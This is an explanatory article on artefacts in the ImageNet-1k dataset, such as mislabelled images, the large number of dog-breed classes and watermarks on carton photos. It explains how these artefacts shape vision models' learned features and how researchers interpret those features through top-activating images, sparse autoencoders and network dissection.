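# Dataset Artefacts in ImageNet and the Features of Models Trained on It

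## What ImageNet contains and how features are read from a model

ImageNet is a database of photographs sorted by what they show. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team presented it in 2009. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research that mentions ImageNet uses a much smaller part of it, ImageNet-1k, which consists of the 1,000 classes that the organisers of a yearly competition (ILSVRC) chose. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won that competition by more than ten percentage points, and researchers have trained and compared image models on ImageNet-1k ever since. Accuracy on its validation images is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026),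 and most people still compute it with the 2012 labels.

The collection also has regularities that need not hold elsewhere. More than a tenth of its classes are dog breeds, some of its photographs carry watermarks, and certain objects often appear beside the labelled one. A dataset artefact is a regularity of this kind that comes from how people selected, photographed, processed or labelled the images. Researchers often encounter these artefacts when they describe what the parts of a trained model respond to. In some cases the model has learned the artefact, but in others the artefact is only in the images or tools that the researchers used to examine the model, and their description is then wrong.

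### How the dataset came about

The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into "synsets" and arranges these in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". For each synset, the builders searched for its synonyms on several image search engines and the photo site Flickr. A search engine returns only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the builders also added words from the parent synset ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Every image therefore came labelled with the synset used to find it.

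Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the candidate pictures. Each worker saw a grid of pictures with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and ticked the pictures that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture. The required level of agreement varied by class, because it takes more votes to be sure that a picture shows a Burmese cat than to be sure that it shows a cat.

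Workers confirmed or rejected one proposed label rather than saying what a picture showed. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers did not know which other classes existed. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert asked whether a terrier is of the proposed breed has little reason to say no. To measure the effect, Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same kind of question about 10,000 validation images, but tested several plausible labels per image, each separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. The human check was therefore unlikely to catch a mistake made by the search engine.

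Estimates of the error rate differ widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues used trained annotators to review all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. That figure covers 1,886 images with no object from any of the 1,000 classes, 2,763 images that fit one class but carry the label of another, and 1,387 images that fit several classes but not the one they are labelled with. Much of the gap probably arises because Russakovsky and colleagues checked whether each label was acceptable, while Volkov and colleagues checked whether it was the best of the 1,000, which is a stricter test. Volkov and colleagues also revised class names and definitions as they went, which can make a previously correct label wrong.

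A correct label may still leave out most of what an image shows. In the new annotation, 33.3% of the validation images need more than one label. Earlier studies found between 11% and 22%. The new share is higher partly because Volkov and colleagues began by labelling every object they could find. When an image needs several labels, its single official label is often arbitrary and typically reflects the search query. In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images in the sample used by Tsipras and colleagues, most annotators picked something other than the labelled object as the main one.

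### Images per class and classes per kind

If class frequency means the number of images per class, ImageNet-1k is nearly balanced. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 of the 1,281,167 training images, and most have 1,300, as *Multi-path Convolutional Neural Networks for Complex Image Classification* (2015) notes. The validation set has exactly 50 images per class.

The other is the number of classes given over to each kind of thing, and this is very uneven. Tsipras and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes by hand into 11 groups:

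| Kind of thing | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Devices | 172 |
| Dogs | 130 |
| Implements, containers, miscellaneous objects | 117 |
| Clothes and coverings | 92 |
| Structures and furnishings | 90 |
| Mammals other than dogs | 88 |
| Vehicles | 68 |
| Food, plants and fungi | 63 |
| Invertebrates | 61 |
| Reptiles, fish and amphibians | 60 |
| Birds | 59 |

The dog group is slightly wider than the 120 domestic breeds that Russakovsky and colleagues count. By either count, dogs have more classes than all other mammals together and about twice as many as birds. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) found 398 animal classes, of which 269 are wild animals, 127 are domestic breeds and two are long extinct. According to the essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, people have three classes, including "scuba diver".

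For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers drew synsets at random from those then available in ImageNet and removed the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether a system could tell apart things that look nearly the same. Birds or cars would also have served that purpose. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the resulting list "a rather skewed subset" of the wider ImageNet hierarchy.

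Having a similar number of images in each class does not balance the kinds of things the dataset shows. Every class has 50 validation images, so the 120 dog breeds account for 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images and the three classes of people account for 150. The breeds also have about 150,000 training images. Dogs are the clearest case of an overrepresented class group, which is a kind of thing that fills far more of a dataset's classes than other kinds do. ImageNet-trained models have correspondingly many dog detectors.

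### Oddities inside single classes

Other artefacts are more specific to particular classes. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues examined several classes image by image. In the validation set, 34 of the 50 images of "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training set also has many images of that building, but it includes a much wider range of planetaria.

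In the "canoe" class, the training images mostly show canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, while all 50 validation images show kayaks. ImageNet-1k has no kayak class. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, on these validation images. It classified 48% of them correctly when the class was named "canoe" and all of them when it was named "kayak". ImageNet's builders used the same method to collect both sets, but they collected the validation images up to three years after the training images.

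Some classes overlap so much that it is hard to say what would distinguish them. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, though WordNet defines both as small portable computers, and Tsipras and colleagues found that the Wikipedia links for the two overlapped. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images, it assigned 35.8% of the "laptop" pictures to "laptop" and 44.6% to "notebook". A network trained to separate these classes can rely only on incidental differences between two sets of search results, perhaps the age of the machines or the style of the product photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found that no model they examined did much better than chance on the most confusable pairs of classes.

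Class names can also be misleading. Of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret", a rare wild animal, one shows a black-footed ferret and 40 show domestic ferrets. In addition, 797 validation images are exact copies of training images but have a different label from the training copy, because the dataset's builders did not look for duplicates across classes. Anyone who uses class names to identify a model's features inherits these errors.

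### Reading a feature

An image model passes a picture through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Each layer consists of neurons. In the networks discussed here, a neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by learned weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. Most image networks repeat the calculation at many positions in the picture, and researchers often keep only the highest or average value.

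A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a curve, fur or a car wheel. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that features correspond to directions. For a picture x, the n neurons of a layer give n activations a₁(x), …, aₙ(x), which one can treat as a point in a space with n dimensions. A direction is a list of n weights v₁, …, vₙ, and the response of the feature to the picture is

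r(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x).

A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Olah and colleagues worked mainly on InceptionV1, the network that won the 2014 competition, and found many neurons with a clear meaning, including families of curve detectors that together cover every orientation. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and suspected that the cause was superposition, in which features share neurons so that a layer can store more features than it has neurons. They described their account as speculative and acknowledged that many researchers doubted whether neurons have such meanings.

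The usual way to find out what a feature responds to is to run a large set of images, called the probe dataset, through the trained model and sort them by r(x). A person, or now often a language model, then looks at the few images with the highest values, called the top-activating images, and writes down what they have in common. The result depends on both the model and the probe dataset. If no probe image contains what the feature responds to most strongly, the top-activating images will show something it responds to less strongly.

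Feature visualisation needs no probe images. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise r(x), until it has synthesised a picture that activates the feature strongly. DeepDream, which produced many dog-filled images in 2015, began as a technique of this type. Olah and colleagues value the method because it establishes a causal link, since everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. But the pictures can be strange (Olah and colleagues' visualisation of a dog-head detector has an impossible geometry), and they do not show how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore used both methods, with ImageNet as the source of the photographs.

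Because one neuron can mix several features, many researchers now look for better directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the n activations of a layer into a longer list of m numbers z₁, …, zₘ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations as a sum b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ, where b is a constant and each d is a learned direction. Each direction, together with its activation z, is called a latent. Researchers interpret latents much as they interpret neurons, by looking at the images that activate them most, and hope that each latent stands for one thing. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for this as inconclusive. In its experiments on image models, the standard measures of how interpretable an SAE is did not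 agree with one another, or with a score for how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from a written explanation of it.

### Three ways for the dataset to get into the description

A statement such as "this latent detects watermarks" can thus depend on three sets of images: those used to train the model, those used to probe it, and those used to fit the SAE. ImageNet often serves as more than one of them.

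Training data shape a network's weights, so if a regularity helps the network sort its training images, the network may learn to represent it. That feature is then present whichever images people later use to look for it. Tsipras and colleagues suspect this happened with the class "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet. Annotators often judged the military uniform to be the main object in these pictures, yet models still answered "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms often appear with the helmet in ImageNet.

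The choice of probe dataset can change how a researcher interprets a model's neurons, even though the weights stay the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used an automatic method to name the neurons of one scene classifier with two different probe datasets. One neuron was labelled "pool-table" with the first dataset and "horse" with the second. The oddities of ImageNet's validation set can mislead researchers in a similar way. If a neuron responds to planetaria of every shape, most of its top-activating validation images may well show the building in Buenos Aires, because most of the available planetarium images do. An observer could easily conclude that the neuron detects only that building. Likewise, a neuron that responds to canoes would look like one that responds to kayaks.

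The features an SAE finds also depend on the data used to fit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that learns only by reconstructing those activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the sum above, if two latents always have the same activation z, then zd₁ + zd₂ = z(d₁ + d₂), so a single latent that points along d₁ + d₂ can replace both. The fitting data can also differ from the model's own training data. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses SAEs fitted on ImageNet images to analyse DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained without labels. ImageNet's selection of subjects can therefore affect the description of a model that was never trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's classes.

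Watermarks illustrate the difference. If many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, a network can learn to treat the watermark as evidence for "carton", as ImageNet-trained models have done. "Watermark detector" is a true description of the feature involved if adding the watermark to a photograph of a lawn raises the feature's response and removing it from a photograph of a carton lowers the response. Watermarks are linked to cartons only because of where the dataset's builders found their pictures, but the detector is as real a part of the model as any curve detector, and it will also respond to watermarks on photographs from elsewhere.

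Suppose a neuron responds to cartons whether or not they have a watermark, and 90% of the carton pictures in the probe dataset happen to have one. If a researcher looks at the nine images that activate the neuron most, the chance that all nine have a watermark is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and the chance that at least eight do is about 77%. The researcher could easily label the neuron "watermark", but that would be wrong, because the neuron responds the same way when the watermark is retouched out. The error comes from how common watermarks are among the probe dataset's carton pictures.

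A feature's top images can look the same whether the feature detects watermarks or the images just happen to contain them. The two cases are especially hard to tell apart when ImageNet is used both to train and to probe the model, because the model could have learned to detect watermarks from the training images, but the probe images contain watermarks whether or not it did. Probing with a dataset that has no watermarks creates the opposite problem, since a real watermark detector would be labelled as something else. An SAE fitted only to images in which cartons and watermarks always appear together might also return one latent for "watermarked carton" even though the network represents the two separately.

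A correct label doesn't show that a feature affects the model's predictions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a feature's top-activating images can look coherent without establishing that the feature has any causal influence on the model's behavior. A network may represent watermarks, for example, without using them to classify images. Testing for an effect requires changing the feature's activation inside the model and checking whether the prediction changes.

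## Why ImageNet models have so many dog detectors

DeepDream, the method described in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), made ImageNet's dogs famous. It feeds a photograph to a trained network, changes the pixels to strengthen whatever a chosen layer has detected, and repeats the process on the changed picture. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, each pass makes it look more like one, until a detailed bird appears. Layers near the input add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers add whole animals, some of them mixtures such as "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". As other people tried the method on higher layers, more and more dogs appeared.

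Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed the animals in DeepDream images to the training data, which they described as mostly images of animals. That is an overstatement for ImageNet-1k, where 398 of the 1,000 classes are animals, and it does not explain why so many of the animals were dogs. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* attributes the dogs to their share of the dataset, about 12%, and credits this explanation to one of ImageNet's creators. Results from networks trained on other images support the general idea that what appears depends on the training data. When Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and used a network trained on photographs of places, they got architecture. The essay also shows DeepDream images from networks trained on places and on cars, and these contain almost no dogs.

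Still, a DeepDream picture is poor evidence of how many dog detectors a network has. The process amplifies its own output, so a few strong detectors might be enough to fill a picture with dogs. Counting the detectors requires examining individual neurons.

### How many dogs there are

Counts of ImageNet-1k's dog breeds differ slightly. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120 in one passage and "more than 120" in another, while *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) gives 118, which is the number of domestic dogs. The class list also contains three wild dogs (the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog), which probably explains the higher counts. The group of 130 "dogs" that Tsipras and colleagues used probably also includes wolves and foxes. If none of the 90 classes replaced by breeds in 2012 was a dog, the 2011 list had only about 28 breeds.

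Dog breeds are hard to tell apart. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), which describes an entry to a separate dog-breed contest in 2012, points out that two breeds of husky can look almost the same while two dogs of one breed can look quite different. A network that has only learned to recognize fur, four legs and a snout will fail to distinguish breeds.

InceptionV1 learned to distinguish similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog or species of monkey. Russakovsky and colleagues compared its mistakes on 1,500 test images with those of a person who had practised on 500 others. Confusions between similar animals made up 37% of the person's errors but only 7% of the network's.

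### Dog neurons in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues found many neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to dogs or parts of dogs, though they gave no count. They thought this unsurprising for a network that has to distinguish over a hundred breeds, but they were surprised by how some of these neurons work together.

One set of dog detectors responds to dog heads and spans four layers. Some of its neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the network keeps the two kinds in separate, mirrored pathways for three layers. Neurons in each pathway excite the next neurons in that pathway and inhibit those in the other, which sharpens the contrast between left and right. Both pathways then excite the same neurons, which therefore respond to heads facing either way.

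The weights also depend on position. A neuron for "head with neck" responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads merge, the regions that excite the merged neuron extend in a different direction for each, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

The network could have used a simpler neuron that added up eyes, fur and snout wherever they occurred. Such a neuron would respond to heads facing either way, but also to a jumble of the same parts. Olah and colleagues had not expected training to produce the more elaborate circuit they found. The need to distinguish breeds may be part of the reason, since snout length and ear position are easier to compare once the direction of the head is known, but nobody can tell this from InceptionV1 alone. Olah and colleagues identified the circuit by examining the weights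 and left testing it by editing those weights to later work. They also noted that some connections bypass the two pathways.

### Cars stored in dog neurons

In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This is an instructive case of superposition because the network had already isolated the car feature before mixing it with others.

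For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, each with an activation of 1 for a different kind of dog, and a car gives all four an activation of 0.5. A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by adding the four activations, halving the sum, subtracting 0.5 and replacing any negative result with zero. Its output is then 0.5 for a car and 0 for a single dog. The first layer thus stores five features in four neurons.

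The scheme fails when two kinds of dog appear together, because their activations also add up to 2 and the next layer would detect a car. Olah and colleagues therefore argue that superposition works as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together, and few ImageNet photographs show both a dog and a car. They think superposition lets the network save neurons for more important tasks.

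In the example, a dog produces twice the activation that a car does, so the top-activating images of all four neurons would be dogs. Someone who labelled the neurons from those images would not learn that the layer also represents cars. A neuron that looks like a dog detector may therefore represent other things too, and a count of dog neurons overstates how much of the layer the network uses for dogs alone.

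### How much of the label a dog detector supplies

Some arithmetic helps explain why a network would learn so much about dogs. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the information gained by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, identifying a picture's label takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits.

A detector that answers "dog or not" supplies part of this. If a fraction p of the pictures are dogs, the answer is worth

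H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Dog breeds make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If all classes are equally common, a perfect dog detector gives 0.52 bits of information about a picture's label. A perfect detector for a single class, such as the dalmatian, gives only 0.011 bits, about a forty-sixth as much. Once a picture is known to show a dog, identifying the breed takes another log₂ 118, or 6.88, bits. Only 11.8% of pictures show dogs, so distinguishing breeds adds an average of 0.118 × 6.88 = 0.81 bits per picture.

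The same calculation works for any group of classes, including the 10 classes of cars that *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) counts in ImageNet-1k.

| Group | Classes | Bits from "in the group or not" | Bits from telling members apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 172 | 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.94 |
| Dogs | 118 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Birds | 59 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Cars | 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
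| Any single class | 1 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |

If the organisers had kept the 28 or so breeds of the 2011 list, the total for dogs would have been about 0.32 bits. Adding more breeds roughly quadrupled it.

These numbers are directly related to the training loss. Networks like InceptionV1 output a probability for each class, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label (in practice with natural logarithms, which only changes the unit). A network with no information about the picture gives every class a probability of 1/1,000 and has a loss of 9.97 bits. If the network has a perfect dog detector and nothing else, its loss is lowest when it gives each breed 1/118 for pictures of dogs and each other class 1/882 for the rest. That loss is 9.44 bits, and the reduction, before rounding, is the 0.52 bits in the table.

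The information a feature carries about the labels is only a proxy for what gradient descent favours, partly because a feature's value depends on which others the network has already learned. On its own, knowing whether an image shows an animal provides 0.97 bits of information about its label. Once the network can detect animals, a dog detector adds only 0.35 bits.

Dogs' share of the loss can also grow during training, because pictures that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence contribute little to each step of gradient descent. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on every picture without a dog, but can only guess the breed when there is one, its loss is 0.07 bits on each picture without a dog and 6.88 bits on each picture with one. Dogs are then 11.8% of the pictures but about 93% of the loss. At that stage, training mostly adjusts the weights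 to distinguish breeds, far more than their share of 0.81 out of 9.97 bits would suggest.

One neuron could in principle supply the 0.52 bits for "dog or not", so the number of bits doesn't determine the number of neurons. InceptionV1's many dog neurons probably help tell breeds apart, either directly or as intermediate steps.

### Groups that share detectors and groups that do not

The devices in the table show another weakness of the proxy. Judged by label information alone, a device detector should be even more useful to a network than a dog detector. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked for neurons in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that respond to whole groups of classes. For each neuron and group, they divided the 25th percentile of the neuron's responses to the group's images by the 75th percentile of its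 responses to all other images. A ratio well above 1 means that the neuron responds to most of the group and little else.

They found such neurons for several groups, including wheeled vehicles, which no neuron in an early layer singled out but some neurons in a later layer did. Birds, mammals and insects stood out through combinations of shape and pose, and fish partly through their backgrounds. For devices they found no neuron whose responses differed clearly between the group and everything else. A stethoscope and a printer have almost no visible property in common, so the network has to detect each device by its own features. (Their device group need not match the 172 classes in the table exactly, though any large group of devices would have the same problem.)

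Two other sources fit this pattern. The essay on DeepDream says that household objects seldom appear in the pictures, although ImageNet has many classes of them, and suggests that this is because they look too different from one another. *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) measured how often AlexNet's mistakes stay within the same larger category. Mistakes about mammals, birds and fruit tended to, while mistakes about tools and home appliances did not. Shared detectors therefore require visual similarity, and dogs are unusually similar because all breeds have the same body parts in the same arrangement.

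Different groups can also share detectors. Some of the neurons that Alsallakh and colleagues found for vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that both have. Such a neuron is neither a car detector nor a dog detector, even though either name would fit many of its top-activating images.

In the same study, AlexNet already separated natural objects from artefacts after one pass through the training data, and narrower groups emerged in the second pass. Once fully trained, it separated dogs from other classes but often confused breeds. InceptionV1, which has more layers, was better at telling such similar classes apart. These results agree with the calculation above, in which the loss from telling dogs from other classes disappears early and the loss from telling breeds apart remains.

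### Many pictures or many breeds

Each breed the organisers added gave models up to 1,300 more dog photographs and one more distinction to learn. Either could explain the dog neurons. The essay on DeepDream emphasises the number of photographs, while Olah and colleagues emphasise the need to tell breeds apart.

The effect of having many dog breeds is easy to separate on paper from the effect of having many dog pictures. Merging the 118 breeds into a single "dog" class while keeping all the pictures would leave the 0.52 bits for "dog or not" unchanged but remove the 0.81 bits for telling breeds apart. Keeping all 118 labels but only as many dog pictures as an ordinary class has would make dogs one picture in 883, and the two values would fall to about 0.013 and 0.008 bits. By this measure, dividing dogs into breeds does little to encourage the network to learn about dogs unless there are also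 many pictures of them.

Huh and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the merging one. They trained AlexNet from scratch on the usual 1.2 million images, but replaced the 1,000 labels with 127 broader ones from higher up in WordNet, then tested the network's features on tasks with other datasets. With the broader labels, the score for detecting objects fell from 58.3 to 55.5, and the score for recognising scenes fell from 52.2 to 48.7. A network that started from random weights scored 41.3 on objects and 35.7 on scenes.

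They also tested whether this network could separate the original fine classes, although it had not been trained on their labels. For each image, they found the images with the most similar activations in a late layer and checked whether these belonged to the same fine class. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine labels. Many of the features that distinguish similar classes therefore develop without training on labels for those classes. This is probably because ears, snouts and coats help to distinguish dogs from cats and also differ between breeds.

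This is weak evidence that the dog pictures, rather than the breed labels, explain the dog detectors. The 15% is an average over many kinds of thing, and Huh and colleagues did not count neurons for dogs or anything else. They also used only AlexNet, which confuses breeds even when trained on the full set of labels and so has fewer breed features to lose. They asked whether deeper networks would behave the same way.

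Labels can also be too coarse for a network to learn fine distinctions from them alone. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* reduced ImageNet to 11 labels, one of which was "dog". A network trained only on these labels did poorly at the original 1,000 classes. When a network was trained to tell each image from all the others, adding the 11 labels raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the right fine class from 42.8% to 51.4%. In that setup, the network had to make fine distinctions to separate individual images rather than to predict breed names.

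ImageNet has many pictures of cars, but it divides them into far fewer classes than its pictures of dogs. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* counts 12,455 car images in the training set, divided into just 10 classes, such as "sports car". Stanford Cars, a dataset with fewer images, has 196 classes based on make, model and year. Training on ImageNet first gave only marginal gains in accuracy on Stanford Cars. The result was similar for a dataset of aircraft models, where one network reached 89.0% with ImageNet training and 88.8% without.

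The paper attributes the small benefit of ImageNet pretraining on cars and aircraft to how poorly ImageNet's labels represent the fine differences between types of each. By contrast, most breeds in a standard dataset of pets correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Many pictures of a subject therefore do not seem to be enough for a model to learn features for fine distinctions, although pretraining also had little room to help with cars and aircraft because networks trained from scratch already did so well on them.

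Together, the studies suggest that ImageNet's many dog pictures would produce dog detectors even if all the dogs shared one label, and that the breed labels add detectors for finer details. It is unknown how many of InceptionV1's dog neurons result from the breed labels.

### Which features get a neuron of their own

Any explanation of the dog neurons also has to account for what the network leaves out, since a layer has a fixed number of neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a small model should divide its neurons among features. If Wᵢ is the direction in which a layer stores feature i, the capacity of that feature is

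Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal strength that lie along the same line have ½ each. A feature that the layer does not store has 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of neurons.

The model's task is to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than inputs. Each input is a feature, and its weight v is its importance. For this task Scherlis and colleagues could solve for the best allocation exactly:

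Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3), cut off at 0 and 1.

Here λ is the marginal benefit a feature must gain from extra capacity to receive it, and it is set so that the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The number k is the kurtosis of the inputs, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for features that are usually absent and occasionally strong.

With two neurons, k = 11, and four features of importance 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the formula becomes Cᵢ = 1.25 vᵢ/λ − 0.25, and setting λ = 1 makes the capacities add up to 2. The most important feature gets a capacity of 1, so it has its own neuron. The two middle features get ½ each and share the other neuron. The last feature gets nothing, although it would have been of some use. If k is 3 or less, sharing a neuron has no benefit, so the model stores the two most important features and ignores the rest.

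The result suggests that ImageNet's dog breeds both added dog detectors and made dog features more important to the loss. This would leave less capacity for other features, so the less important ones would have to share neurons or drop out. The car feature spread over dog neurons looks like an example, but the match is imperfect. In the model, a feature with a full dimension doesn't share it, so dog neurons that also carry cars would have to represent dog features of middling importance. The model also assumes that features occur independently, whereas an ImageNet photograph of a dog is much less likely than others to show a car. Finally, the model has a single layer and a known list of features, unlike InceptionV1.

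Huh and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to whether unrelated classes compete. They split ImageNet into 522 mostly inanimate classes and 478 mostly living ones, then trained one network on each half and one on everything. When they retrained only the last layer of the full network for one half, it did worse than the network trained on that half alone. When they split the classes at random, so that both halves included dogs, the full network did better than the networks trained on one half. Training on poodles thus seems to help a network recognise huskies, but training on fire engines does not. Huh and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in how training progressed rather than in having too few neurons. After much longer training of all layers, including the living things did improve performance on the inanimate classes.

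### Networks trained on scenes

Comparing networks that have the same design but different training images shows the dataset's influence more directly. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) introduced a method for this, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau et al., 2017) extended it. The method uses a probe dataset, Broden, which has 1,197 concepts. People have marked most of the objects, parts and materials in it pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method finds the regions where its activation is in the top 0.5% and compares them with the regions marked for each concept. The neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap is more than 4% of the area the two cover together.

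Zhou and colleagues compared five network designs, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. The networks trained on Places had detectors for more concepts. Their explanation is that a scene consists of many objects, so detecting stoves, cupboards and tables helps a network recognise kitchens.

However, the measure puts ImageNet networks at a disadvantage. It counts distinct concepts, so fifty neurons that all match "dog" add only one to the total. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron for something narrower than Broden's concepts, such as a terrier's ears, may match none of them well enough to count. An ImageNet network could have as many meaningful neurons as a scene network and still score lower because so many of them respond to dogs. On some object datasets, the ImageNet version of one network was more accurate than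 the scene version despite having fewer object detectors.

The scene networks have dog detectors too. Bau and colleagues show at least two dog neurons in each of three networks trained on Places365, a version of the collection with 365 types of scene and no classes for dogs. The best match in each network has an overlap of more than 20%, five times the threshold. A network can therefore develop a dog neuron without breed labels or any other label for dogs. Dogs presumably appear often enough in parks and living rooms to help the network recognise those scenes.

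The number of dog neurons in a network changes when it is retrained on different data. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on Places365, did the reverse with another AlexNet, and tracked the 256 neurons of one layer in each. In the network retrained on Places365, a white-dog detector became a waterfall detector, after stages in which it best matched "white" and "crystalline". Two other dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which are common in the dataset's pasture and corral scenes. In the network retrained on ImageNet, several neurons became dog detectors, including one that had matched "hair" and changed early in the retraining.

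Since Broden was the probe dataset throughout, these changes must come from the networks. They also show that training reuses features the network already has. In the network that moved from ImageNet to scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour, while only 8 showed no clear resemblance. In one of the clearer cases, the waterfall neuron kept responding to white, uneven textures.

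Zhou and colleagues did not report how many dog neurons each network had before and after retraining. ImageNet also has both more dog pictures and more dog labels than Places, so the retraining cannot separate their effects.

One experiment supports the idea that features compete for neurons. When researchers tripled the width of a layer from 256 to 768 neurons and trained the network on scenes, it developed detectors for many more concepts, with about the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few. The narrower layer had evidently been too small for all the concepts the network could use. In an ImageNet model of limited width, the neurons that respond to dogs may therefore take the place of detectors for other things.

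### What carries over to other models

Networks trained on scenes also develop dog neurons, even without dog labels. But the number of dog neurons depends on which pictures and labels people chose, and it can change when the same network trains on something else. If someone picks neurons at random from an ImageNet model and describes what they respond to, dogs will be far more prominent in the description than they are in most photographs, because of the training data rather than the network's design.

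It is less clear whether the dog-head circuit is typical of vision models. The circuit detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then merges them, which would be a sensible way to recognise any object that looks different from its two sides. Olah and colleagues found simple features such as curve detectors in several networks, including some trained on scenes, but they had no such comparison for the dog heads. A network not trained to distinguish breeds might recognise dogs from a cruder jumble of parts.

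Training the same architecture separately on the 2011 and 2012 class lists would show how the extra dog classes changed the number of dog neurons, provided the neurons were counted using the same probe dataset for both networks. A third network, trained on the 2012 images with all dog breeds merged into one class, would show how much of the change came from the breed labels and how much from the images.

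## Watermarks as learned features

ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but networks trained on it still learn to detect them. The best-known case involves the class "carton". Many of its training photographs have a line of Chinese characters across the middle naming a carton factory or a person to contact there. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) suspect that the link between cartons and watermarks already existed on the web. Many of the photographs in search results for "carton" are presumably sellers' advertisements.

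### From the photograph to the carton score

A mark can be strong evidence for a class even if most pictures of that class lack it. Suppose 400 of the 1,300 carton photographs have the mark, and so do 400 of the other 1.28 million training images (these numbers are invented). A random training image has a 0.1% chance of being a carton photograph, but a random image with the mark has a 50% chance. A network can therefore lower its training loss by learning to detect the mark.

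The last layer of a typical network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, the mark multiplies the odds of "carton" by about 1,000, which is the same as adding ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the carton score. Because the score is a sum, a watermark unit adds about the same amount whatever else is in the picture. If the "goldfish" score is higher than the "carton" score by less than 6.9, adding the mark changes the prediction to "carton". Li and colleagues show this happening with a photograph of a goldfish.

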